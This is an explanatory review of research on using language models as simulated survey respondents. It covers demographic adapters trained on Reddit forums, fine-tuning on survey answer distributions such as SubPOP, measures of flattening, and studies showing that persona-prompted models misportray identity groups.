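| Adapter | Answer |
|---|---|
| American | Gun laws affect only people who obey the law, and locking up criminals works better |
| German | Would never own a gun, opposes a total ban and asks why the laws should change now |
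| Latin American | "I wish we had any gun laws. At all." |
| Men | Wants strict enforcement of the current laws |
| Women | "Hell yeah!", followed by praise for Australia's laws |
| Liberal | Wants a national registry, a waiting period and a limit on guns per person |
| Conservative | "No. I believe in more guns." |
| Old people | Begins with "Yes" and then talks about being responsible for one's own safety |

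The answers are lively and differ from one another, but each is a single sample from a model that could have produced a different one. In the first version, the American answer was for stricter gun laws and included the claim that a law-abiding citizen has no need to own an AK-47. The later American answer is against stricter laws, although both models were trained on the same forum.

Five of the eleven answers, including the liberal and conservative ones, are word for word the same in both papers. Two different models would rarely produce identical paragraphs by chance, so it is unclear whether those five show what the new adapters do. The researchers also reduced each answer to "yes" or "no" in a separate table, but some entries don't match the full answers. Old people and teenagers are both marked "no", although the teenagers' full answer asks for more background checks and limits on certain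 guns.

The Decoder, a technology news site, objected in *OpinionGPT demonstrates the impact of training data on AI bias* that the project encourages the biases it is meant to study, since there is no such person as "the American" who favors stricter gun laws. The objection is fair because OpinionGPT's website shows only one answer per group. It would be weaker if the website showed how 500 answers for each group split.

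### One label carries others

The full "women" answer is mostly about being Australian. Its narrator describes how hard it is to get a gun in Australia and wants the United States to learn from countries with less gun violence. In the first version, the narrator under the same label was a gun owner who called herself a "progressive democrat", and the Latin American answer included "I'm a leftist". Haller and colleagues take such answers as a sign that the training data mixes several identities under one label.

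That is unavoidable, because everyone who answers in AskWomen also has a country, an age and a political outlook. For countries alone, the share of women on the forum who give a certain answer is

p(answer | forum) = Σ p(answer | country, forum) × p(country | forum)

where the sum runs over all countries. An Australian answer is therefore not a mistake in itself, since some women are Australian. The difficulty is that p(country | forum) may be far from the share of women who live in each country, and nobody knows what it is.

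This can make groups appear to differ when they don't. Suppose that men and women agree completely within each country, with 50% of Americans and 90% of Australians in favor of stricter gun laws. If the writers in the women's forum are 70% American and 30% Australian, 62% of them favor stricter laws. If the writers in the men's forum are 95% American and 5% Australian, 52% do. Two adapters that copied their forums perfectly would then show a gender gap of 10 percentage points, all of it due to where the writers live.

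A survey researcher can check for this by comparing men and women within each country, but Reddit replies rarely include the writer's country. Haller and colleagues balanced gender in two of their groups, teenagers and people over 30, by taking 10,000 pairs from each group's male forum and 10,000 from its female forum. They also planned to combine traits in labels such as "conservative Germans". *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (2026) does combine traits, joining eight demographic adapters to match one person's profile. But with forum text, each added trait leaves fewer replies to train on, and the German forum fell short of the target even without being divided by politics.

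### Testing the adapters on a world survey

Reading sample answers can't show whether an adapter matches its group, so Williams and colleagues, again including Akbik, compared the adapters with the World Values Survey. This academic survey covers social, political and religious values in many countries. They chose 193 questions that made sense in every country and didn't depend on earlier answers. They tested ten groups, leaving out teenagers because the survey interviews only adults.

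The tested adapters were built on Phi-3 Mini, which has 3.8 billion weights, less than a third as many as the Llama 2 model in the 2024 paper. A smaller model may follow survey instructions less reliably and capture less of the variety within a group, so the results don't necessarily apply to the adapters built on Llama 2.

The researchers compared the adapters with persona prompting, in which they told the ordinary Phi-3 Mini to answer as, for example, "a person born and raised in a Latin American country". They also ran the model with neither an adapter nor a persona. They collected 500 answers per question from each of 21 setups, about two million in total.

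The survey and the forums sample different people. The survey's women, for example, live in all the countries it covers, while the women on the forum write in English on Reddit. An adapter could therefore copy its forum perfectly and still match the survey badly. A bad score is fair if the adapter is supposed to represent women in general, but we can't tell from it whether the training failed or the forum was a poor sample.

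### Closer on single questions, with too much disagreement

The average distance between answer distributions, where lower is better, was 0.198 for the adapters and 0.219 for persona prompting. The adapters improved on the unprompted model for all ten groups, and prompting did so for all except liberals. The adapters improved more than prompting did in eight groups. They did less well on people from the Middle East and old people, and Williams and colleagues suggest this may be because Reddit has too little text by these groups.

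The adapters did better than prompting at all five temperatures the researchers tried, but the lead was small. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, from 0.6 to 0.9 improved the adapters' score by 0.025, slightly more than their lead over prompting.

The adapters also often overstated how much the members of a group disagree. Prompting understated it (flattening), perhaps in part because the prompt asked for the responses that someone from the group "is likely to give". Liberals and conservatives were an exception, as both methods showed too little disagreement within each group.

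The models' answers showed too much disagreement, which is surprising because training on the most upvoted replies should make a forum look more united than it is. The extra variety may come from the order of the answer options rather than from the forums. Williams and colleagues found that the models tended to choose options near the end of the list, so they reversed the order for half of the samples. On a scale from 0 to 1, the women's adapter had an average answer of 0.54 with the original order and 0.26 with the reversed one. Combining the two halves makes this sensitivity to order look like disagreement within the group.

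A gap of that size adds about 0.02 to the variance, a standard measure of spread, which averaged 0.109 for the adapters. So the order of the options could explain a noticeable part of the apparent disagreement. The liberal and conservative adapters, which showed too little disagreement, were also the least affected by order. But order can't be the full explanation, because it affected the prompted model about as much on average, and that model's answers still varied too little.

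Depending on the adapter, 5.5% to 14.4% of responses matched none of the options, and the liberal adapter had the highest rate. With prompting, the rate was 5% to 6%. Among the people surveyed, less than 3% of each group lacked a valid answer.

### Which opinions go together

Williams and colleagues then tested whether the models had learned how opinions are related. For each of the 175 questions whose answers have an order, they calculated the average answer of each of the ten groups. They then correlated these averages for every pair of questions, which gave 15,225 correlations. Two questions have a high correlation if the groups that score high on one also score high on the other. Finally, they scored how well the pattern of correlations in each method's answers matched the pattern in the survey. A score of 1 means the two patterns match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

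To find out how high a score could be, they randomly split each group in half and compared the halves. They also repeated the comparison with the questions grouped into 12 topics, such as religious values and security.

| Level | Adapters | Persona prompting | Two halves of the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 0.594 | 0.625 | 0.999 |
| Topics | 0.449 | 0.362 | 0.997 |

Prompting and the adapters both scored far above zero, but well below the score from comparing the survey's two halves with each other. Prompting did slightly better on single questions, while the adapters did better on topics.

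Both methods reproduced links between particular questions better than links between broad areas such as religion and security. In the abstract of the published paper, Williams and colleagues conclude that neither method "aligns with human correlation patterns". This slightly understates the single-question results, which show a moderate match.

The adapters can be closer on single questions but slightly behind on how those questions are related because the two tests measure different things. Suppose that three groups have average answers of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on one question and the same averages on a second, so the correlation between the questions is 1. A model that gives 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 on the first question and 0.55, 0.5 and 0.45 on the second is never off by more than 0.15, but the correlation between its answers is −1.

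A method can therefore improve its distance score by moving its answers for every group toward those of people in general, without learning how the groups differ. This may be part of what the adapters did. A prompted model, by contrast, can use stereotypes about how groups differ, some of which are presumably right.

Each correlation in the test is based on only ten averages, so a single unusual group can change many correlations at once. The two halves of the survey agree almost perfectly, which shows that the averages are precise, but not that ten groups are enough to learn how opinions are related.

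### Correct answers from people who do not exist

The same problem can affect individuals within a group. Suppose 100 people answer whether religion is important to them and whether divorce is acceptable, and exactly half say yes to each question. The table shows how their answers combine, alongside those of two models whose answers are also 50% yes on each question.

| Religion is important | Divorce is acceptable | Real people | Model A | Model B |
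|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 45 | 25 | 50 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| No | No | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 45 | 25 | 50 |

Model A draws each answer separately from the correct distribution. It scores perfectly on single questions, but half of its simulated people hold combinations of views that only one in ten real people hold. If nobody in the real group held those combinations, half of the simulated people would match no real member. Model B makes the opposite mistake by simulating only people who fit the stereotype, so it leaves out religious people who accept divorce.

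Williams and colleagues could not check for either mistake because they drew every answer independently, so no simulated person answered more than one question. They suggest that future tests let a model see its earlier answers as it fills in a whole survey.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) did examine individual respondents. It used three American surveys and prompted three models with the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of each real participant. The models' opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and health care for veterans, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's, so prompted models resemble model B. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, the most capable of the three, was the most extreme, although the researchers tested it on only one survey and had it answer all the questions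 at once.

For comparison, Bang and colleagues produced answers without a language model by drawing each one separately from the true distribution for the respondent's party. This is model A with real data. Correlations between unrelated issues were 0.49 times the human level. Some correlation remained because Democrats and Republicans differ on many questions, which links the answers even when each is drawn independently. The other half of the human correlation comes from differences among members of the same party, which a separate distribution for each question can't reproduce.

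Many models show this excessive correlation. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with people on 52 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and found that the models' opinions were much more strongly correlated with one another than people's were. Accounting for the demographic traits in the prompts weakened the correlations far more for the models than for people, which suggests that the models rely too heavily on those traits.

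Making a model answer more randomly lowers the correlations, but it also makes the simulated people less consistent across repeated answers to the same questions. Real people differ from their party on particular issues and mostly keep those differences. In tests by Bang and colleagues with Qwen, an open model, the usual ways of adding variety produced only 33% to 59% of the consistency that real people showed over ten days.

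Bang and colleagues therefore gave each simulated person fixed values and fixed departures from the party line, then adjusted the answers to match each party's overall results. On the same survey, this method's error in the correlations was 1.68. Other prompting methods had errors of 2.24 to 2.54 once their answers were about as consistent as people's, and two samples of real people differed by 1.10. The method assigns the departures at random, so it can make a simulated public more realistic without information about which real person holds which unusual combination of views.

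## Models trained on survey answers instead of prose

An adapter trained on a forum can at best imitate the people who post there. Pollsters know much more about the people they question, so several research teams train models on survey answers instead of prose. These models learn what share of a group chose each answer to a question, and their training uses no text written by the group's members.

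In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and Ladhak (2023) compared language models' answers to public opinion poll questions with those of 60 American demographic groups. The mismatch was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Prompting the models to answer as a particular group did not remove it. Their question set, OpinionQA, has become a standard test.

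### Learning the shares

Suh and colleagues built a training set called SubPOP from 3,229 questions in the American Trends Panel, a series of surveys by the Pew Research Center. For each question, they calculated the weighted distribution of answers for 22 groups, each defined by a single trait such as living in the South, earning under $30,000 or being Hindu. They set aside another 133 questions from the General Social Survey for testing. The dataset contains about 70,000 pairs of a group and its answer distribution.

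In one example, the model reads that the respondent lives in the South, followed by a question about how likely a woman is to lose a promotion to a less qualified man. The options run from A, "very likely", to D, "very unlikely", with E for refusing to answer. The training program looks up the probability that the model gives to each letter and adjusts a LoRA adapter to reduce

D = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

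where p(a) is the share of southerners who chose answer a, q(a) is the model's probability for it, and the sum runs over all the answers. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which He and colleagues used to compare generated and real tweets.

Training with this formula has the same goal as ordinary next-word training. If the researchers had fed in every southerner's answer as a separate example, the average penalty would have been −Σ p(a) log q(a), which differs from D only by a term that doesn't depend on the model. Suh and colleagues checked this by copying each answer in proportion to its popularity. Training on 100 copies per question gave almost the same result as training on the shares, but used a hundred times as much data.

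The divergence is largest when a model rules out answers that people give. In the earlier example, people split 10%, 40%, 30% and 20% over a four-point scale, and the model answered 0%, 80%, 20% and 0%. Its divergence is infinite because it gives no chance to answers that 30% of the people chose. A model that gives each answer 25% has a divergence of only 0.11.

### How much closer the answers came

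Suh and colleagues trained four models and compared each with the same model before that training, prompted to answer for a particular group. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance for all 22 groups, where lower is better.

| Model | OpinionQA, prompted | OpinionQA, trained | General Social Survey, prompted | General Social Survey, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
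| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Equal guess for every answer | 0.178 | | 0.208 | |
| Random sample of the same people | 0.031 | | 0.033 | |

The researchers report a 32% to 46% reduction on OpinionQA, though the averages in the table give 32% to 40%. Either range is a large improvement. The smallest trained model beat the largest prompted one, which has ten times as many weights. With prompting alone, the smallest model did barely better than assigning every answer the same probability.

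Even a random sample of the group would score 0.031, so only the distance above that was avoidable. Training the smallest model removed an average of 46.7% of this avoidable distance, ranging from 38% to 54% across the 22 groups. Suh and colleagues attribute the similar improvement across groups to using the same number of training examples for each, a balance that forum data lacks.

They also tried Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that fine-tunes six models on text from different communities and has an assistant model choose among their comments. Its error rate in picking the group's most common answer was 55.6%, compared with 72.7% for prompting. But its distance on OpinionQA was 0.285, far worse than giving every answer equal probability. Training on prose may not explain this poor result, because the assistant model tends to put nearly all its probability on one answer, whatever the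 six community models wrote.

The gains in the General Social Survey columns were about as large, even though a different organization writes those questions and recruits its own respondents. Neither test shows that the models can forecast opinion, though. Pew numbers its surveys in order, and 12 of the 14 behind OpinionQA came before the first one in the training data, so the models were mostly filling in older opinions from newer ones. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that how well the models would follow a change of opinion is an open question.

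### Groups the model had not seen

Pollsters would most like predictions for groups that nobody has surveyed yet. SubPOP's training data has no age groups, but when Suh and colleagues asked the smallest trained model to answer as people of various ages, it still removed 44.7% of the avoidable distance on average. The distance for people aged 65 and over, whom Santurkar and colleagues had singled out as poorly represented, fell from 0.195 to 0.115, but they remained the worst match of the four age groups.

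An improvement like this could also come from the model merely moving toward the answers of people in general, as the Reddit adapters may have done. To check for this, Suh and colleagues told the model to answer as one group and compared its answers with those of another. If the group label affects the model's answers, the distance between the two sets of answers should grow as the groups become less alike.

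For levels of education, the trained model's errors were larger when the label was further from the real group's schooling, much as people with very different schooling disagree more. The training data had included only college graduates and people who didn't finish high school, but the model also handled the levels in between. The original model's errors showed no such pattern, so its answers hardly depended on the label in any sensible way.

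The method did worst on people whose race Pew records as "other", for whom it removed only 27.5% of the avoidable distance. Suh and colleagues suspect that these people are too varied for a model to infer their views from those of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans. That seems right, and it points to a limit of the approach, since people grouped as "other" may have little in common beyond that label.

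### Why the most common answer is a bad target

Training on each group's most common answer discards the disagreement within the group that the model is supposed to learn. It does simplify the data, because each example then looks like an ordinary question with one correct answer.

For the people who split 10/40/30/20, the target becomes 0/100/0/0. The penalty is now −log q(2), which is smallest when the model gives answer 2 every time. A model that fully minimizes this penalty would be 0.8 steps away from the group's real answers, while a 25/25/25/25 guess, which requires no knowledge of the group, is 0.2 steps away.

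Training a model on each group's most common answer can also exaggerate or hide differences between groups. If 51% of men and 49% of women favor a law, the target answer is "yes" for every man and "no" for every woman. If 51% of men and 95% of women favor it, the target is "yes" for everyone, which hides a 44-point difference.

Suh and colleagues trained the smallest Llama 2 model on survey answers in two ways. Trained on only the most common answer to each question, it scored 0.163 on OpinionQA (lower is better), only slightly below the 0.173 it got from prompting. The score fell to 0.106 when they trained it on the full distribution of answers to the same questions, so most of the improvement came from including the less common answers.

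Researchers still train models on survey answers, which are a simpler target than prose. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) tried to correct models for the groups they represented worst. They compared models with the World Values Survey on one question, how important God is in the respondent's life, on a scale from 1 to 10. They divided respondents from China, the United States and Slovakia into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education. They used Slovakia in place of Poland, which the survey had not covered.

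Bielik, a Polish model, did worst on five groups of Americans. For men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, it answered 5 to the God question about 90% of the time, while 37% of the real men had answered 10. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained an adapter on these five groups' most common answers to 236 other questions, none of them about religion. Training took less than 15 minutes. The distance on the God question then fell for all five groups, by 16.8% on average.

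The researchers take this as a sign that the adapter had learned cultural patterns that carry over from one subject to another, but their other results make that doubtful. Results for Slovak groups improved by 10.4%, although no Slovak had contributed to the training data, and results for Chinese groups got 50.2% worse. The average answer was 6.7 among Americans, 6.4 among Slovaks and 2.8 among Chinese people. An adapter that raised every answer would produce this pattern, and Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that the adapter shifted answers globally. The five groups on which Bielik did worst were all American before training and all older Chinese people afterward.

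The same training failed with Qwen, a Chinese model that did worst on Chinese groups. Its performance got worse on four of the five groups it was trained on and barely changed on the fifth.

The choice of target is probably only part of the problem. All five of Bielik's training groups were American, so training never required the adapter to connect the word "American" in the prompt with anything. In SubPOP, the same question appears for 22 groups, and a model can lower its penalty only by telling them apart. Czolgowski and Iyasele did not train a version on full distributions for comparison, and a single question about religion is limited evidence. But anyone correcting a model for one group should check the other groups individually, since the average over all the groups outside the training data showed no significant harm.

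### Counting how often two answers match

Flattening has its own measure, which ignores whether the model favors the right answers and looks only at how varied they are. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, ask how likely it is that two answers, drawn independently, are the same. To find this collision probability, square each answer's share and add up the squares:

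- People: 0.1² + 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.30
- Model: 0² + 0.8² + 0.2² + 0² = 0.68

The collision ratio is the model's collision probability divided by the people's, here 0.68 / 0.30, or about 2.3. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as the group's. A higher ratio means they are too uniform, and a lower one means they are too varied. Dividing 1 by each collision probability gives the number of equally popular options that would produce the same variety, which is about 3.3 for the people and 1.5 for the model.

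A model can have a ratio of 1 and still be inaccurate. One that answered 20/30/40/10 would have that ratio but get every share wrong, so the ratio is useful only alongside a distance measure.

Skobelev and colleagues prove that a model that has learned its target distribution well can't give answers that are much more alike than the real ones, although many researchers suspect that language models are too uniform by nature. The model's collision probability differs from the real one by at most the square root of D, the divergence that SubPOP's training reduces. In our example, where the real collision probability is 0.30, a D of 0.01 means the model's can be at most 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, or about 1.33 times the real one. If D is 0.0001, that ratio can be at most about 1.03.

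The proof compares pairs of people's answers with pairs of the model's answers. The chance that the two answers in a pair match can differ between people and the model by at most the share of pairs that would have to change to turn one set into the other. Pinsker's inequality limits that share to the square root of half the divergence between the two sets of pairs. Because the answers in a pair are independent, that divergence is twice the divergence for a single answer, so the difference is at most the square root of the single-answer divergence.

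When a model has seen too little data, most kinds of error in its probabilities make matches more likely, but an error that lowers the probability of popular answers makes matches less likely and can outweigh the other errors.

Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned four small assistant models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on individual answers from the General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. They described each respondent by traits such as age, sex, region and education, and compared each model's answers with those of groups of at least 60 people who shared all the listed traits. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, and all three gave their most uniform answers on the World Values Survey. The fourth, a Qwen model, already had a median ratio close to 1.

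With more than about 3,000 training examples, where one example is one person's answer to one question, every model's median ratio stayed within 10% of 1 on every survey. With fewer examples, training could push the ratio away from 1. The Qwen model that had started at 0.99 on the General Social Survey rose to 2.22 before it recovered. Fine-tuning a model on a few hundred answers may therefore make the group flatter than it was before.

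Three thousand answers are far too few to learn how each group splits on each question. The General Social Survey part alone had 376 questions, which leaves about eight answers for each. The models may first have learned how much people in surveys usually disagree. Matching a particular group's answers took more data. The median share of answers that would have to change to match the real group kept falling as the data grew, from between 32% and 76% before training to between 6% and 11% with the full datasets of more than a million examples.

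The test behind those last figures was relatively easy, because the models had trained on other people's answers to the same questions and the comparison included people from the training data. When Skobelev and colleagues used only people whom the models had never seen, the median ratios were still between 1.03 and 1.08, so the variety didn't depend on including people from the training data. But a pollster could also learn how a group answers an old question from a table of past results, so SubPOP's test on new questions is harder.

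### Adding traits together

SubPOP describes people by one trait at a time, while real people have many. Training a separate adapter for each combination of traits soon becomes impractical. Two sexes, 4 age groups, 3 levels of education and 20 countries make 480 combinations, and most surveys would have only a few people in many of them.

*Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* proposes one adapter for each value of each trait, 29 in total, plus a shared adapter. The researchers first train the shared adapter on survey questions with randomly chosen answers, so it learns to reply with a valid option without picking up opinions. They then train the trait adapters together on real answers, switching on only those that fit each respondent. To simulate an older Kenyan woman with a degree, the program adds the adapters for "older", "Kenya", "woman" and "degree"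 to the original weights, even if the training data included no such person.

On the World Values Survey, this reduced the divergence from real answers by up to 52.8% compared with the best competing method. The reduction varied by model, and was about 30% for Llama 3.1 and 10% for Qwen 3.5. The tests also showed that a model can predict individual answers more accurately without matching the overall distribution of answers more closely. An ordinary LoRA adapter on Llama 3.1 predicted 48.1% of individual answers correctly, against 37.4% for persona prompting, but its Wasserstein distance from the real distribution was slightly worse, at 0.288 against 0.266. The combined adapters were about as accurate as the ordinary one, at 48.4%, but reduced the distance to 0.172.

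The case for adding adapters together assumes that each trait shifts opinion by the same amount regardless of the person's other traits. Suppose a degree makes young people more favorable to some policy and old people less so. One fixed shift for "degree" can't represent both effects. The researchers say the method doesn't need the assumption to hold strictly, and their results support this, but the combinations of traits that break it are also the ones a pollster would most want to know about.

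### Learning from the wrong people

All these methods depend on good surveys, which are getting harder to run as fewer people agree to take part. In *Learning from Convenience Samples*, Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025) tested what a model can learn from unrepresentative ones. They used a 2017 German election study and predicted how a random fifth of its participants had voted. In separate experiments, they trained models only on students, only on people in the eastern state of Thuringia, or only on the unemployed.

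When trained on four-fifths of the participants, fine-tuned Llama models did no better than standard statistical classifiers, which cost much less to run. The language models had an advantage when the training samples were lopsided. After training on students alone, who made up 6% of the participants, the versions with 3 and 8 billion weights came considerably closer to the overall vote shares than the classifiers did. The language models' earlier training text included information about pensioners, which a classifier trained only on students lacks, and fine-tuning on the students' answers can still train a language model to use that information.

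The advantage was smaller for Thuringia, where the fine-tuned models and the classifiers made similar mistakes, such as predicting too few votes for the Greens. It disappeared for the unemployed, who were only 2% of the participants. OpenAI's GPT-4o made the best predictions for that group without any fine-tuning, although it predicted too many votes for parties at the extremes and hardly ever predicted that someone would stay home. Holtdirk and colleagues drew their samples from a high-quality survey, but real volunteers may be unrepresentative in ways that no survey question records. The models had presumably also been trained on text about the 2017 result, an advantage they wouldn't have before an election.

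A more cautious approach is to keep the human survey and let the model improve it. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, use a method called prediction-powered inference. It needs an ordinary survey and a much larger file, such as census data, that lists people's traits but not their opinions. A model predicts an answer for everyone in both. The estimate is then

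average prediction in the large file + average of (real answer − prediction) in the survey

Suppose that 52% of 1,000 survey participants support a policy. The model predicts 63% for these people and 60% for the large file. Its prediction is 11 points too high for the participants, whose real answers are known, so the researchers subtract 11 points from 60% and get 49%. This is lower than the survey's 52% because the sample happened to include slightly too many of the kinds of people who tend to support the policy.

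If a model is wrong by the same amount for everyone, the correction removes the error. The gain in precision depends on how closely the predictions rise and fall with the real answers. If they explain a share R² of the variation in those answers, a survey of n people becomes as precise as one of about n / (1 − R²). With an R² of 0.10, 1,000 interviews are as precise as about 1,110 would be without the predictions.

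In tests on 83 questions about opinions and health, Wei and Zhu found gains of 7% to 12% when they used conventional models trained on survey answers to estimate averages. Simulated respondents from language models gave smaller gains. These gains fall far short of the promise of replacing human respondents, but the estimates don't depend on the model being right. Researchers can measure the error in a fully simulated survey only by surveying real people, whose answers they could then use instead.

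### Does training teach opinions or draw them out?

The model trained on SubPOP succeeded with groups missing from its training data. It can't have learned young people's views from data that never mention age, so it must already have contained some information about those views, and training must have made it use that information.

More direct evidence comes from inside the models. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, and only the final step, called the unembedding, turns these into a score for each possible token. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to read an answer directly from the numbers. Jahanparast, Hong and Chang found in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* (2026) that answers read from inside the models matched those of 22 demographic groups 52% to 66% better than the models' output did. Reading answers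 this way worked about as well as fine-tuning and took almost 300 times less computation.

The knowledge appeared in the middle layers, and Jahanparast and colleagues traced its loss to the unembedding. They also found internal features that respond to particular groups. Strengthening or weakening these features moved the model's answers toward or away from the corresponding group, which suggests that the model uses them.

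Similar gaps exist for questions with correct answers. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes two probes, one trained to find the correct option and the other to find the option the model is about to choose. It reports that the first was right more often than the model itself, and that the second often predicted the model's choice with over 90% accuracy. The model's internal state could therefore contain the correct answer even when the model chose a different one. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026), which applies the idea to voting preferences, cites earlier work in which judging answers by a model's internal state was 40% better on average than judging them by its output.

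Training on a random quarter of SubPOP gave three of the models 72% to 78% of the improvement they got from training on all of it. This also suggests that the survey questions did not each teach a separate fact about Americans, because the other three-quarters would then probably have added more.

But a probe is itself trained on answers, so it may have learned some of what it appears to find. Improvement also never stopped entirely as SubPOP grew. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would reduce Mistral's distance from 0.096 to 0.07, which would be odd if training only drew out what the model already knew. Most likely, a modest amount of survey data draws out most of that knowledge, and further data slowly adds to it.

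Such a model is harder to trust on a question that no survey in its training data resembles, because its answer for Muslims or Hindus then comes mainly from pre-training, as it would with a persona prompt. Weighting a survey properly doesn't correct what the model learned in pre-training. After SubPOP training, those two groups had some of the largest distances, at about 0.16 for the smallest Llama 2. Part of that is noise from small samples, but training also removed less of the avoidable distance for them than for the average group, about 38%.

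### Answers without reasons

A survey-trained model learns how likely a group is to choose each answer, for example that 30% will choose C, but its survey training doesn't include their reasons. If asked to explain the choice, it has to rely on the original model's general knowledge and may give an explanation that nobody in the group would. The forum adapters do give reasons, but nobody can say how many members of the group share them.

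The model is also limited to questions that pollsters thought of. People on a forum choose their own subjects and sometimes reject the terms of a question, which a list of options doesn't allow. Because the training data covers each question separately, the model can match the distribution of answers to every question and still produce combinations of answers that no real person would give.

A model trained on survey answers is of little use to someone who wants to pass a machine off as a person in an argument, because it can't argue. It could still help them decide what to argue and with whom. A model that predicts how small groups will answer questions nobody has asked them is as useful for targeting a campaign as for testing a questionnaire.

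## Simulated respondents checked against the people they stand for

Most simulated respondents are ordinary assistant models with a persona prompt. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) object to using such models in place of people because they flatten groups and misportray them, showing a group as outsiders describe it rather than as its members speak. To test this, they compared models with people who hold an identity and with people who only imagine holding it.

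### Members, outsiders and four models

The study covered 16 identities based on race, gender, race and gender combined, age or disability. For each identity, 100 people who had it answered as themselves, and another 100 who did not have it imitated someone who did. All 3,200 participants came from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in online research.

In the summer of 2023, Wang and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, a model whose makers had removed moralizing replies from its training data. They prompted each model to speak from the perspective of, for example, a Black woman living in America. One question was about what it is like to be such a person in American society, and others were about politics or whether a message was toxic. For politics, the researchers picked the subjects on which answers to a national survey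 were most closely linked to the trait in question. People and models answered in their own words, so their answers showed their reasoning as well as their positions.

To find out whether a model answered more like members of a group or outsiders, the researchers deleted phrases that revealed identity, such as "as a woman", and converted each answer into numbers that represent its meaning. They then measured the distance from each model answer to the nearest answer by a member and the nearest by an outsider. Five other measures used shared words, average distances or ratings on a five-point scale.

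Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons per identity on the question about life in America. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The two political questions gave 48 comparisons per identity, and the models were closer to the outsiders in 32 for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. The toxicity question showed no such effect because the label hardly changed anyone's answer. On immigration, one model speaking as a person with impaired vision wrote that it might "not be able to visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border".

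Two details weaken these counts a little. In many cases the members' and outsiders' answers did not differ significantly, so being closer to one set may mean little. Some participants also seem to have used a language model. One of the researchers read a sample of the answers about life in America and suspected this in 8 of 100 outsiders' answers about women but in none of the women's own. For non-binary people, the researcher suspected it in 6 of the outsiders' answers and 2 of the members' own. Machine-written answers among the outsiders' would make the models look closer to outsiders, especially on measures that use only the nearest answer.

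### Why a label brings in outsiders' views

The argument for misportrayal starts from the fact that online text rarely names its author's identity. A blind person who writes about taxes seldom mentions being blind, so a model gets little chance to connect blindness with what blind people write. When the word "blind" does appear, the text is often about blind people, and its author may well be sighted. A persona prompt uses exactly that word, so it leads the model to text in which outsiders have a large share. In symbols,

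p(answer | label) = w × p(answer | label, member) + (1 − w) × p(answer | label, outsider)

where w is the share of text containing the label that members of the group wrote. Suppose that eyesight comes up in 10% of what blind people write about immigration under that label, and in 80% of what outsiders write for them. If w is 0.25, the model brings up eyesight 62.5% of the time.

Wang and colleagues suspect that w is lowest for the groups that did worst. White Americans rarely remark on their own race, while other people do, and non-binary people and people with impaired vision are often the subject of discussions they take no part in. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the results, and confirming it would require estimating w for each group.

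A model may also be able to learn more from unlabeled text than the argument implies. Lee and colleagues showed that a model can often guess a Reddit user's party from comments on other subjects, so even unlabeled text carries clues about its author. A prompt that contains only a label gives the model none of those clues.

### Does likelihood training cause flattening?

The evidence for flattening is stronger than the evidence for misportrayal. On every question, all four models gave less varied answers than people by nearly all of the study's four measures of variety. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points on the rating scale. When the models spoke as non-binary people, their answers often included complaints that others ignored their pronouns. One real participant wrote about using both "he" and "they", a complication that did not appear in the models'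 answers.

Wang and colleagues argue that less common views within a group disappear because the training objective rewards a model for giving high probability to more likely text.

The penalty in next-word training is smallest when a model reproduces the real split of views, so the objective itself pushes against flattening. Skobelev and colleagues proved that a model close to its target distribution can't be much more uniform than the target.

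Post-training is a more likely cause, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the original training, because all four models were assistants, including the uncensored one. Wang and colleagues suspect post-training in the case of the two GPT models. The label may also contribute. If text that names non-binary people is mostly about pronouns, a model can accurately reproduce the variety of that text and still mention pronouns far more often than non-binary people do.

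The right fix depends on the cause, because if the training objective itself erased minority views, training on a group's own answers would erase them again.

### Harm from accurate answers

Wang and colleagues would object to using a model instead of people even if a future model answered exactly as the group would, because they also care about who gets to speak. They point to disability research, in which sighted people have worn blindfolds to find out what blindness is like. Relatives and caretakers have often spoken for autistic people and asked for medical treatment, while autistic people themselves preferred accommodations and less stigma.

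They think the harm depends on the question. When a researcher asks what it is like to be a woman in America, a woman's answer counts because she is a woman, and a model lacks that standing even if it produces the same words. Identity matters less when the task is to label a message as toxic, so they would allow simulation there in some cases. They also worry that cheap predictions will make asking people look like a waste of money. Because simulated respondents cost almost nothing, a researcher can add thousands of them until a weak effect looks statistically significant.

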